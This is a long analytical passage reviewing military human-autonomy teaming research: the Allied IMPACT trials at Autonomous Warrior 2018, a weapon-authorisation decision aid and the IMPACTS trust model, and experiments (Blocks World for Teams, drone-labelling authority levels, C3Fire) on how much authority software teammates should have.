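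Frost and colleagues suggested comparing people's performance with the redesigned Task Manager and the original. They expected participants to be more effective with the redesign and to prefer it. Because the redesign introduced the bars, colours and columns together, the test could show whether the three helped as a set, but each would have to be tested separately to learn which ones to keep.

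## Allied IMPACT at Autonomous Warrior 2018: seven experts rate a five-nation system

Allied IMPACT, or AIM, was a multinational extension of AFRL's station. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States developed it through The Technical Cooperation Program, under which the five countries share defence research. In November 2018 they took it to HMAS Creswell, a naval base on Jervis Bay in Australia, for an exercise called Autonomous Warrior. There, seven military SMEs watched an expert use it to direct real and simulated vehicles, and also operated it themselves in simulation. Most thought very highly of it.

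Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) said in an announcement during the exercise that an unmanned vehicle usually needs at least one person at a control station built for that vehicle, so a navy that buys more vehicles also needs more operators. The five countries therefore wanted one person to be able to direct a mixed fleet. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) describes the goal as moving from four people running one machine to one person running more than ten.

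### Joining 22 components

Fourteen organisations supplied the 22 components of AIM, and more than 100 scientists from eight laboratories worked on the demonstration. The components exchanged messages through a central hub, so the team needed only one link per component instead of up to 231 direct links between them.

Dstl brought three systems to the exercise. COMPACT manages the policies that autonomous vehicles must follow when they share an area with crewed ones. MAPLE coordinates squads of unmanned vehicles and puts their data on a warship's tactical display. MAST is a fast experimental boat whose automation ranges from basic remote control to planning its own route. Pongracic and colleagues quote Commander Paul Hornsby, who compared controlling such different machines together to getting "lions, tigers and bears to hunt as one species".

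The integration is the achievement that least needs expert ratings, since a test can show whether the components exchange messages and the vehicles move. But it also creates a problem for the operator, because a single new piece of information can change the map, the limits on where vehicles may go, the available tasks and their likely results. Someone directing a dozen vehicles can't trace all these changes by hand.

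### The recommender and the narrator

The recommender started from the available intelligence, simulated how an adversary might behave, and suggested the areas where a search for threats was most likely to succeed. It used simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms, which find good solutions without checking every possibility. Simulated annealing makes small changes to one solution and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck early on. Evolutionary algorithms keep the best of a batch of solutions and vary them to produce the next batch.

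The recommender also used Bayesian learning, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives. For example, intelligence might give a 60% chance that a smuggler's boat is in a northern cove and a 40% chance that it is in a southern one. An aircraft searches the northern cove and sees nothing. If the aircraft had a 50% chance of spotting a boat there, the probability that the boat is in the northern cove falls to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%, and the southern cove becomes the better place to look. An operator who sees only the new recommendation may well want to know why it changed.

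AIM had a narrator for such questions, a virtual human who spoke while a map and other displays illustrated the account. It could brief the operator on a mission, report a vehicle's status or explain a recommendation. Steven Wark and three other developers described it in a paper for the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). A tracking program monitored the messages on the hub and recorded each report and task, the events that created or changed them, and the person, vehicle or program responsible. The program could trace these records from a changed intelligence report to the tasks it affected, or back to the report when the operator asked why an aircraft's task needed another look.

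A full reading of those records would be tedious, so another program arranged them as a tree, with the main point at the root and background and elaboration on the branches. It could prune the tree to suit what the operator already knew and how busy she was. A busy operator might hear only that new intelligence had cast doubt on the aircraft's search area, while a less busy one could also hear where the intelligence came from. The operator got a notice when an explanation was ready and could play it when it suited her.

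This kind of explanation shows where a recommendation came from, which helps when the operator knows that one of the sources is bad. It is less useful for judging whether the recommendation is good, because even a well-documented chain of records can start from a false report.

Explanations on request have some experimental support. In the same proceedings, Mor Vered and colleagues compared letting people choose which parts of an agent's reasoning to see with showing them all of it in a fixed order. People who could choose performed equally well, had a lower workload and trusted the agent significantly more. Pongracic and colleagues report no such comparison for AIM's narrator and no separate result for the recommender.

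### The weapon-authorisation aid

Canada's defence research agency contributed the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, a decision aid that leads the crew of an unmanned aircraft through the steps required before they fire on someone. Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) write in *IMPACTS* that the agency developed the aid in response to its earlier trials, in which crews lost track of the situation while engaging a target and failed their missions.

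The full process has ten steps and can take hours. The crew must first complete a checklist confirming the target's identity, then ask an outside authority for permission to use force. They estimate the collateral damage while they plan the attack. When both are done, they ask the same authority for permission to release the weapon. Someone has to keep the target in view throughout.

A status board shows everyone which steps are complete, what comes next and why a step has stalled. If the authority refuses a request, the crew can see which checklist items were missing or inadequate. The software checks the planned strike against the rules of engagement and laws of armed conflict programmed into it. If the strike would break them, the software blocks the launch and suggests an alternative to the authority, such as a non-lethal response. Within AIM, the software tracked what each vehicle could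 do and which vehicles the planner was considering, and it estimated collateral damage automatically.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale grades how far a computer can act without a person, so it does not cover this aid. The aid can stop a person from acting, but a human authority outside the crew still decides whether to fire. Officers may have liked it because it ensured that a human had approved the shot, so their praise is poor evidence that they want software to make more of the decisions about using weapons.

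### Watching and operating

The exercise used two of the standard formats. The same seven subject-matter experts, from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, took part in both.

| | Live trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 6 | 7 |
| At the controls | an experienced AIM operator | the SMEs, in turn |
| What the SMEs did | watched, commented and rated | operated AIM, then rated it |
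| Vehicles | real and simulated | all simulated |
| Scenario | smuggling, protecting a unit, or an attack on a base | an hour with elements of all three, 4 types of event and 35 tasks |

In the live trials, the SMEs typed their observations into a logging system as events unfolded. Another tool recorded the mission and the state of the vehicles, and the evaluation team later used this record to review the key moments with the group. This is a good way to collect specific criticism, since people forget details quickly. But it also meant that the SMEs heard one another's views during the exercise, so a confident colleague's praise for a feature may have raised the others' ratings of it.

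There were seven simulated trials and seven SMEs, so each SME presumably operated AIM in one hour-long trial. The live and simulated trials ran in parallel, so SMEs who operated AIM later had probably seen more of the expert's work than those who went earlier. This would have helped them and may explain some of the differences between the SMEs' results.

### What the team measured

One operator managed 17 vehicles, six real and the rest simulated. The SMEs controlled only simulated vehicles, so this figure must come from the live trials, when the experienced operator was using AIM. An officer with a few days' training might manage fewer vehicles, or manage 17 less well.

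The other performance figures presumably describe the SMEs' own runs, because the team collected performance data in the simulated trials. Average mission completeness was above 92%. If the measure counted all 35 tasks equally, a typical SME left fewer than three undone. Responding to an intruder took 100.5 seconds on average (SD 28.3). Answering a question from the commander took 69 seconds on average (SD 45), and the wide spread suggests that many answers were quick and a few were very slow. More than 95% of the answers were correct.

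These are respectable results for people new to a complicated prototype. It is hard to say whether 100 seconds is fast, because it would be soon enough if an intruder were still ten minutes from anything important but far too slow if the intruder were already at the fuel store.

The SMEs rated their situation awareness as high overall. One wrote that they "could easily figure out what my assets were doing". The commander's questions help check these ratings. They resemble SAGAT, except that the screens stay on. An operator who doesn't know the answer can look it up or ask the software, so the 95% accuracy reflects the operator and the station together. It also doesn't measure awareness of events that the commander never asked about.

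Workload came mostly from time pressure and mental effort. Pongracic and colleagues considered it acceptable, "with some shedding of lower value tasks". Shedding tasks may have helped keep the workload acceptable, and it is often sensible. For example, an operator who skips a routine photograph to deal with an armed intruder has made a good decision, even though it lowers her completeness score. To judge the shedding, an evaluator would need to know which tasks each SME dropped and what else was happening at the time.

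The team also planned to measure usability with SUS, the accuracy of weapon engagements, and how often the operator's actions set off warnings from the plan monitor or broke COMPACT's policies. Pongracic and colleagues report no figures for these. The violation counts would have been especially interesting, because an operator can finish 92% of a mission quickly and still send aircraft through airspace they should have avoided.

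### Uneven trust

SMEs rated their trust in AIM on seven scales from 1 to 7, once after operating it and again at the end of the exercise. The scales covered reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security. Pongracic and colleagues say only that the results for trust and teaming "varied somewhat", and suggest that the system was immature, that the SMEs did not fully understand it, or both.

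Some of the variation may have come from the questionnaire. It defined reliability as the system's ability to perform tasks as specified, and dependability as its ability to be relied upon to perform tasks as specified. If an SME rated one 6 and the other 4, it would be hard to know what to fix. Security meant protection against accidents and deliberate attacks, which few officers could judge after an hour of using the system.

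Uneven trust was not necessarily a bad result either. A prototype that joins 22 components from 14 organisations is likely to have faults, so an SME who trusted it less than the others did may have had better calibrated trust. Pongracic and colleagues do not report which recommendations the SMEs accepted, so we cannot tell whose trust was better calibrated.

The change between the two trust ratings could show whether trust grew or shrank with experience, but neither Pongracic and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues give the scores from either round. One expert wrote that people would need more practice to build proficiency and trust and to learn the system's nuances.

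### "Great value" compared with what?

Six of the seven SMEs said the AIM concept had "great value" for future operations with unmanned vehicles. Six thought it could reduce the number of people needed, and all seven thought it could shorten operators' response times to new events. With only seven respondents, the margin of error is wide, and the results are also hard to interpret without knowing what alternative the SMEs had in mind.

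Neither account of the exercise describes a low-autonomy run. Pongracic and colleagues list several earlier events in the programme, including ones at Dayton and Portsmouth in 2017, but report no comparison of autonomy levels from those either. The station could probably have supported a low-autonomy run, since Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces*, describe AFRL's version as allowing anything from manual to fully autonomous control. An AIM run with manual control would mainly have needed more of the SMEs' time, which was no doubt scarce in a three-week exercise with real vehicles.

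The ratings were therefore comparisons with whatever each SME knew or imagined, and their comments suggest that this varied. One wanted AIM's approach to spread to current systems for countering unmanned vehicles, so was probably comparing it with those. Another wrote that AIM could "create plays quicker than a human", which compares it with a person planning by hand. A third expected operators to respond "much faster" but did not say faster than what.

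The obvious comparison for staffing was today's practice of at least one operator per vehicle. The SMEs had just watched one person direct 17 vehicles, so they would have found it hard to deny that the concept could reduce staffing. But some of the reduction might come from putting every vehicle on one map with one set of controls, rather than from the agents. The SMEs had no chance to see how many vehicles one person could handle on the same station without the agents. Their answers also concern only operators, and a unit still needs people to launch, recover and repair the vehicles.

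All seven experts predicted that responses would be slower without AIM's agents, and this opinion would have been the easiest to test. The team already had an average response time of 100.5 seconds with the agents working, but there is no measurement for the same people with the agents off, so the prediction rests on professional judgement alone.

Some of the SMEs gave reasons for their judgements. Two pointed to features that could plausibly save time: the cueing of events and the speed with which the software builds a plan. However, the published comments represent the panel unevenly. Pongracic and colleagues print seven different comments from four SMEs, and one person made four of the seven. None of the comments explains why one SME did not see great value in AIM, though a developer could probably learn more from that explanation than from further praise.

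### From praise for the aid to a theory of trust

Four of the seven SMEs named the weapon-authorisation aid as one of AIM's top three strengths. The significance of this depends on how many features they noticed. If each SME had picked three of the 22 components at random, four or more would have chosen the aid less than 1% of the time. But many of those components worked out of sight. If the SMEs were in effect choosing among eight visible features, the probability rises to about one in four.

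The comments are more persuasive than the count because they give reasons for liking a particular component. One SME liked that the aid "doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission". Another comment was that it was "the most trustworthy of the whole thing", with better awareness, less work and less room for human error. These remarks are decent evidence that some experienced officers wanted such an aid and understood its purpose.

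Hou and colleagues go further, writing that the evaluation clearly demonstrated the aid's effectiveness and that the aid reduces engagement times and errors. Yet they also acknowledge that the exercise was too complex to assess individual technologies against the experimental measures, including the trust ratings. We therefore can't tell from the exercise how much time the aid saved or how many errors it prevented. To measure this, crews would have to work through similar engagements with and without the aid, including some in which the target looks legitimate but permission is missing.

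Their larger claim concerns IMPACTS, the trust model that they say guided the aid's design. (Despite its name, it has nothing to do with AFRL's station.) The model holds that people will trust an autonomous system if it has seven characteristics:

- **Intention:** it supports the human's goals and makes its own aims clear.
- **Measurability:** people can observe and assess what it does.
- **Performance:** it behaves reliably and predictably.
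- **Adaptivity:** it adjusts to changes in the person, the system and the surroundings.
- **Communication:** information passes both ways between it and the human.
- **Transparency:** people can see its status and reasoning.
- **Security:** it withstands accidents and attacks.

Hou and colleagues built the aid according to the model and treat the SMEs' praise of the aid as support for the model, but the aid could be good for other reasons. The designers also used a cognitive task analysis, a detailed study of the decisions a crew has to make, to work out what to automate. A team that had done the same analysis without knowing about IMPACTS might well have produced a checklist, a status board and a lock on the weapon. The agency's researchers were already publishing on the authority pathway in 2016.

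*IMPACT* (Hou, 2020) presented an earlier version of the model with six characteristics: intention, measurability, predictability, agility, communication and transparency. It also cited positive feedback from subject-matter experts at a large joint exercise, apparently the same one. The 2021 paper replaced predictability with performance and agility with adaptivity, and added security. If the same feedback supports both versions, it can't show which is right, or whether adding security improved the model.

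The praise is equally hard to trace to any one characteristic. Hou and colleagues count the status board as evidence of intention, performance, communication and transparency. An SME's comment that the board gives "great visibility of engagement status" might support transparency, or it might just mean that the board is well laid out. The case for security is weaker. The aid checks a planned strike against programmed rules, and Hou and colleagues present this as protection even against deliberate cyber-attacks. But an attacker could get a strike through that check by feeding the aid false data about where civilians were.

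Hou and colleagues concede much of this near the end of their paper, where they write that the exercise tested the model only indirectly and that all seven characteristics need further empirical validation. This describes their evidence more fairly than their claim in the abstract that the feedback "demonstrated" the model's usefulness as a design principle.

By April 2022, researchers were using the model as an analysis and design tool for managing trust between soldiers and robots, and were developing a way to measure that trust in real time (IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine, 2022). *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* (Hou, 2024) presents it as a system-level framework of requirements for software that continuously monitors and adjusts human trust in AI.

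Meeting each of the seven requirements costs money, so it would be useful to know which ones matter. The authorisation aid would be convenient to test first. Researchers could build two otherwise identical versions, one that explains why a step has stalled and one that shows only that it has. Crews would use both, and in some runs the aid would make a mistake, such as clearing a strike based on an outdated damage estimate. If transparency works as the model predicts, crews should catch more of those mistakes with the fuller explanations and still accept the aid's advice when it is right.

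## Agents that wait for orders and agents with a role of their own

Frost and colleagues used AFRL's original station to make the kind of comparison that the AIM trials lacked. They gave each participant a teammate and varied whether it waited for orders or had a job of its own. The same 24 people provided the Task Manager ratings.

### One base, two ways to divide the work

Participants used the IMPACT station to defend a base, and each participant and teammate had their own vehicles. In the operator-driven structure, the participant assigned the teammate's tasks, which researchers call supervisory control. In the role-driven structure, the teammate had its own responsibilities and could start on them without an assignment.

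Suppose a boat approaches the shore just as a sensor on the northern fence goes off. With an operator-driven teammate, the operator has to read both reports, decide who should handle each, and hand one to the teammate. If she is busy planning a search, the fence alarm goes unanswered until she turns to it, even though the teammate has a free vehicle. A role-driven teammate responsible for the fence sends the vehicle at once.

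Each participant did four half-hour trials, using both structures on a simpler and a more complex mission, so the comparison of structures is within-subject. The comparison of human and autonomous teammates is between two groups of twelve. Frost and colleagues don't say whether any of the 24 had military experience.

When the teammate had its own role, teams performed better on every measure and workload was lower. Performance did not differ between human and autonomous teammates, but all-human teams communicated more, and participants rated human teammates higher on trust and reliability.

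The lower workload partly follows from the design, because the role-driven structure removes the work of handing out tasks. The performance result is more informative, because a teammate that chose its own tasks might have duplicated the participant's work or neglected something urgent. If either happened, it happened too rarely to cancel the benefit.

### More authority with the same abilities

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, the freedom to decide what to do. The base-defence experiment compared levels of autonomy by increasing the teammate's self-directedness. The teammate could do the same things in both structures, so its self-sufficiency did not change.

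People easily confuse an agent's authority with its ability because new software often brings more of both. The difference matters because a commander can change an agent's authority with an order, while engineers may need years to add a new ability. Authority also needs to match ability. People trust an agent too much if they let it decide things it can't handle well, and they waste it if it could do more than they allow.

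This suggests that the role-driven structure did better because making the teammate wait for orders wasted some of its ability. The teammate was evidently competent enough to run part of the defence. With a less competent teammate, the operator-driven structure might have worked better.

### A person behind the autonomy

A member of the research team apparently played the part of the autonomous teammate, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. Nancy Cooke, who studies human-autonomy teams, argued in a 2019 keynote that this method lets the team's needs guide the development of autonomy. Engineers can use it to find out what people want from a machine teammate before building one.

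However, if a person was making the autonomous teammate's decisions, the experiment measured the benefit of giving a role to a teammate with human judgement. Similar performance with the human and autonomous teammates would then be expected. With only twelve people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

The lower trust in the autonomous teammate is harder to explain, though participants may have been responding partly to the label "autonomous". *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes 46 all-human teams in which some participants believed that their teammates were autonomous agents. In interviews afterwards, these participants described their teamwork differently from the others. But the human teammates in the base-defence experiment also communicated more, and people may reasonably trust a teammate more when they hear from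 them more often.

Roles also have a drawback that may not show up in half an hour of base defence. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) point out that giving each team member a separate function reduces the need to coordinate, but makes it hard to shift work when one member is unexpectedly overloaded. If three boats arrive at once and the fence is quiet, a teammate responsible only for the fence can do little to help. The alternative is to give each member some resources of every type, so that any member can handle a whole incident.

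The Task Manager was a partial remedy because it let teammates trade subtasks. Frost and colleagues also planned to explore whether one operator could borrow another's vehicle for a set period. Trading and borrowing require some of the coordination that separate roles avoid, so their value depends on how often one teammate is overloaded while the other has spare time.

### Blocks World for Teams

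Johnson and colleagues set out to show that giving agents as much autonomy as they can handle, as the role-driven result might suggest, can go wrong even when the agent is faultless. Their experiment used a computer game called Blocks World for Teams, in which a human and a software agent collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a specified order. Each player controls a figure on the screen and sees only the blocks in the room that figure is in. The players can't see each other.

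The agent remembered everything it had seen, did every task efficiently and never dropped a block. The only thing it told the human was when it had finished a task. The researchers left out any other help with coordination to see what effect more autonomy would have without it.

They compared four conditions:

| Condition | Orders the human could give | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Go to a room, enter it, pick up a block and so on | Nothing |
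| Combined steps | Go to and enter a room, carry a colour to the drop zone | Nothing |
| Find and deliver | Find a colour, deliver a colour | Which rooms to search |
| Whole task | Achieve the goal | Which blocks to fetch, where to search and when to deliver |

Sheridan and Verplank's scale couldn't distinguish the first two conditions, because the agent made no decisions in either. The researchers therefore also used neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive. Combined steps keep the agent busy longer than single steps. In the whole-task condition, the human could give one order and ignore the agent for the rest of the game.

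The participants were 24 students at Delft University of Technology, aged 19 to 39. They practised on a simplified version until they were proficient, then played once in each condition. Afterwards they ranked the four agents by how demanding each was to work with, how aware they had felt of what it was doing and would do next, and how much they would like to play with it again. Playing and ranking required no military expertise, so using students is less of a drawback here than in a trial of a military planning tool.

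### Less work and less awareness

As autonomy increased, the agent became less demanding to work with and the number of orders fell. But participants also felt less aware of what it was doing, a loss the researchers call opacity.

They used the Friedman test, which checks whether people's rankings differ more than chance would explain. With four conditions, a value above 7.815 counts as statistically significant. Dividing the test value by N(k − 1), where N is the number of people and k the number of conditions, gives Kendall's W. This runs from 0, when participants' rankings show no agreement, to 1, when everyone ranks the conditions identically. Here the divisor is 24 × 3 = 72:

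| Ranking | Friedman value | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| How demanding the agent was | 34.225 | 0.48 |
| Awareness of the agent's actions | 49.700 | 0.69 |
| Preference | 22.150 | 0.31 |

Participants agreed most strongly about awareness and much less about which agent they wanted. The find and deliver agent was the favourite, and 15 of the 24 participants (63%) thought it had produced the best team performance. Only four (17%) thought the whole-task agent had.

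People who preferred the find and deliver agent gave reasons that included "predictable", "shared information" and "automatic, but still have control". One person answered "low burden", although the whole-task agent needed fewer orders, and another answered "cleverest", although the whole-task agent could do everything this one could and more. When an agent takes over completely, its teammate has few chances to see it do anything clever. A military panel could also misjudge which agent is more capable, so its ratings of capability are a poor substitute for testing what an agent can do.

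### Did the team get worse?

On average, teams finished faster as autonomy increased and then slower again in the whole-task condition, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical coordination error, such as both players fetching the same colour, might add 30 seconds. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation and the runs are independent, a study would need roughly 450 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second delay.

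The researchers add that the whole-task condition was not the fastest for 83% of participants. This is weak evidence against the whole-task agent, because the figure would average 75% if all four conditions were equally good. The difference amounts to two people, and chance alone would produce a result at least this unfavourable to the agent about a quarter of the time.

The evidence on coordination is stronger. When both players held blocks of the same colour at the same time, one block was redundant, and this rarely happened except in the whole-task condition. The agent also blocked the human from entering a room significantly more often in that condition than in any other. Humans lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five with the whole-task agent and three with the single-step agent. Ten losses are too few to conclude much from, and one careless player could account for several.

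The agent's idle time fell sharply as its autonomy rose, so the whole-task version would rank best on that measure alone. But the players entered about the same number of rooms and delivered about the same number of blocks in every condition, so keeping the agent busy didn't achieve much.

More autonomy therefore made coordination worse, but the experiment did not show that it made the team slower. Whether the agent "made no mistakes" depends on the standard. It did its own part perfectly, but it could fetch a red block while a teammate was already carrying one, because it had no way to find out. A human who did that would have made a mistake, or at least should have asked.

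### What autonomy left out

This is a failure to manage interdependence, which *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines as the relationships that people and machines rely on to manage dependencies in joint work. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the work can't proceed unless they are met. For example, a robot that can't open doors needs someone to open them. Others are soft, meaning help, such as a warning that a colleague is running late, is optional but would make the work faster or more reliable.

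By this definition, the whole-task agent had no hard dependency on the human, because it could have finished the game by itself. All the time the pair lost came from soft dependencies, since each could have helped the other work faster by saying which rooms they had searched or which colour they were fetching. A developer who asks only whether an agent can do the job alone will overlook soft dependencies.

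Dividing up tasks doesn't remove the problem either, because one task often affects another. Resolving one dependency can also create a new one. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog helps the person navigate, but now the person needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

More freedom for the agent helped in the base-defence experiment but caused collisions in the blocks game. Differences in how teammates divided work and shared information may explain this. The base-defence teammates had separate vehicles and, in the role-driven structure, separate responsibilities, so they had fewer reasons to get in each other's way. The Task Manager also showed them who was doing what. The players in the blocks game shared rooms, blocks and a single sequence of deliveries, but had almost no information about each other. The National Academies reach a similar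 conclusion from Endsley's experiments, in which the effects of automation depended strongly on how designers combined it with human tasks.

Neither experiment shows directly that better coordination would have solved the problem, because neither varied coordination support separately from the agent's autonomy. In the blocks game, participants in the whole-task condition also couldn't give the agent smaller orders. They might have disliked the condition because they couldn't see what the agent was doing or because they couldn't change what it was doing. Having the whole-task agent display text such as "fetching red from room 6" would test the first explanation, and letting participants override its choice would test the second.

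### Coactive design

The designers answer these problems with coactive design, which starts from what people and machines need from each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, had already called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing complex teams, because the levels neglect interdependence. The 2014 method requires observability, directability and predictability. TECUMSA's developers used the first two, but here they apply in both directions, so the machine must also be able to observe and influence the human. Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.

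Designers first break the work into small tasks and list the abilities each task requires. They then colour a table to show who could perform each task and who could support the performer. For a performer, green means fully able, yellow means able but not perfectly reliable, orange means partly able, and red means unable. For a supporter, green means help would improve efficiency, yellow means it would improve reliability, orange means the performer must have it, and red means no useful help is possible.

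In the blocks game, "find a red block" would be green for both players as performers. It would also be green for both as supporters, because either could save the other a search by reporting what was in a room. In an ordinary task allocation, the designer would stop after finding that the agent could do the search, but a designer using the table would also ask what information the players should exchange during it.

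IHMC, the research institute where Johnson worked, used the method to design the operator interface for its team in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's advanced research agency. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis that bases its own interfaces on coactive design, cites an analysis attributing the team's success to the method. But contest results are weak evidence for a design method, because teams also differ in their programmers, software and how much they practise.

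Coordination also takes time. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) calls a team "blind" when the robot shares too little information, a description that fits the whole-task condition well. It also warns that interdependence can give operators more than they can process in the time available. For example, an agent that announced every room it entered would soon distract an operator with a dozen vehicles. Johnson and colleagues likewise advise designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability for the work, rather than as much as possible.

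Operators may also need longer training with more capable agents. Matthew Johnson and Alonso Vera argued in 2019 that a machine's ability to interact with people must grow along with its other abilities. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) quotes their example of advanced airliners, which typically take pilots longer to learn than the aircraft they replaced.

In *Exploring Human Autonomy Teaming Methods in Challenging Environments*, military researchers Stensrud, Valaker and Nummedal (2023) suggest that fixed levels of automation work better and cost less in simple, stable conditions, while coactive design suits complex, changing ones. For underwater vehicles, this might mean fixed levels in familiar home waters and coactive design off a poorly mapped foreign coast. They have not tested the idea, but they propose comparing the approaches in both settings and varying complexity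 separately from the pace of change. The two can differ, since a harbour full of wrecks is complicated but changes slowly, while a single speedboat heading for a fuel pier is simple but leaves very little time to coordinate.

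## Simulator experiments that vary how much an agent may decide

The agent in the blocks game made no mistakes in its own part of the task, so its human teammate never had to correct it. Military agents will make mistakes, and a common reason for limiting their authority is to let a person catch those mistakes. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works in a surveillance task where the agents got about one label in twelve wrong.

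### Four drones and four degrees of authority

Each participant supervised four simulated drones, which flew separate routes looking for soldiers. The participant had to make sure every target had the right label (friendly, enemy or neutral) and, at the end, choose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy. Each mission lasted five minutes.

In every condition the drones flew themselves and photographed what they took to be targets. The conditions differed in who labelled the photographs:

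| Condition | What the agent did | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Offered no label | Chose a label and confirmed it |
| Advice | Suggested a label in a message | Chose a label and confirmed it |
| Consent | Selected a label | Confirmed or changed it |
| Veto | Selected and confirmed a label | Could review and change it afterwards |

The names "veto" and "manual" are a little misleading. A veto on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 6, lets a person stop an action before it happens. Here the agent acted first and the participant could correct it later, so the researchers put this condition at level 7. In the "manual" condition, agents still flew the drones and found most of the targets. In terms of the four-stage model, the experiment kept information acquisition the same and varied how much the agent did in choosing and recording a label. Participants also used the same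 station in every condition, so the comparison is much cleaner than the one between IMPACT and its baseline.

The US Air Force paid for the study, but the participants were not selected for military experience. The researchers recruited them by email, flyers and social media. Their average age was 24, and more than half had never flown a drone. They spent about ten minutes on a training slideshow and three minutes on a practice mission, then flew one mission in each condition, in an order that varied between participants. Of the 49 who finished, the analysis includes 41:

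| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants were significantly more accurate, and had significantly lower workload and distress, in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. Manual and advice did not differ significantly from each other, nor did consent and veto. The gain in accuracy was modest, at a little over one target per mission.

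Much of the accuracy in the veto condition came from the agents. They missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two of the 24 they found. If the score counted all 26, a participant who did nothing would have had 22 right, about 85%, so supervision added roughly one correct identification. In the manual condition, participants worked harder and did about as well as the agents would have done alone.

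### Who caught the agents' mistakes

Participants left more wrong labels uncorrected as the agents' authority rose, with the most in the veto condition. They could also photograph targets that the agents had flown past. They found more of these targets with advice and consent than in the manual condition, and the fewest with veto.

Rebensky and colleagues attribute the poor results with veto to complacency. The interface may partly explain the uncorrected labels, because the software filed each photograph under "solved" and participants had to decide to open it, whereas with consent they had to click on every one. The interface explains the missed targets less well. Participants in the veto condition had the least labelling to do and the most time to watch the camera feeds, yet they spotted the fewest targets that the agents had missed.

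The researchers suggest showing the agent's confidence in each label so that people know which ones to check. This would help with low-confidence labels, but not with wrong labels given high confidence or with targets the agent failed to detect.

Route choices are weaker evidence. People chose the wrong route least often with advice and consent, which Rebensky and colleagues take as support for intermediate levels of autonomy. However, even the largest gap, four mistakes versus none, would arise by chance about one time in eight.

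### Ratings of the four conditions

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers also counted the photographs that participants took themselves, as a sign of distrust, and found the most in the advice condition. This measure is doubtful because they had told participants that the agents would miss about one target in ten. Participants who took extra photographs may have trusted the agents about as much as they deserved and had enough time to check.

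The analysis also left out six people with extreme scores for trust or for the number of photographs taken. Removing outliers is common, but in a study of trust it makes participants' trust look more uniform than it was.

At the end, participants rated how effectively each condition had helped them. They rated advice lowest, significantly below both manual and consent, although accuracy and workload were almost the same with advice as in the manual condition. Several participants explained that they still had to do the labelling themselves, so the advice only gave them more to read and weigh.

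Consent did much better than advice, although in both conditions the agent gave the same information, was equally accurate and left the final decision to the participant. One difference was that the label was already filled in with consent. Another was the wording, since the agent "thinks" a target is an enemy when it advises but has "marked" it as one when it asks for consent. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that "thinks" made people doubt the agent. Some participants wrongly believed that the agent was more accurate with consent. A designer could therefore improve ratings a good deal by changing only a default or a verb.

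Consent had the highest average rating, but its lead over manual and veto was not statistically significant. One participant called consent "the perfect balance of teamwork between the operator and the agent". Veto scored the same as manual, even though participants were more accurate with veto and found it less work. Some disliked giving up the decision, including one who wrote "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing".

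### Handing over tasks in a firefighting game

Rebensky and colleagues told participants how much the agent would do, whereas five Army officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School studied what people would choose to hand over. For their master's project, *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (2021), Brown, Folger and colleagues had 20 people fight a simulated forest fire with help from what they believed was an automated agent. The participants came from the school, were mostly or entirely mid-grade officers, and had not used the game before.

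The game, C3Fire, shows a map with fire trucks, which put out fires, and water trucks, which refill them. Participants moved trucks with the mouse and typed requests to the agent in a chat box. They had a practice session, then three ten-minute scenarios:

| Scenario | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| Low automation | Refill one truck per request |
| Medium automation | Refill two trucks per request and warn when a truck was low on water |
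| High automation | Refill three trucks per request and ask permission to refill others |

Brown and colleagues matched these to levels 1, 3 and 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the match is loose, since an agent that refills a truck on request already does more than level 1 allows. The scenarios differed mainly in how much work fitted into a single message, as with single and combined steps in the blocks game. Only the high-automation agent, which proposed refills and waited for a "y", clearly took on some of the decision-making.

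All participants used the three versions in order from low to high autonomy, because the team worried that people would behave inconsistently if a capable agent suddenly became a limited one. The fires and trucks were in the same places each time, on a map that the team only rotated by 90 degrees, so participants had already fought the same fire twice before they used the most capable agent.

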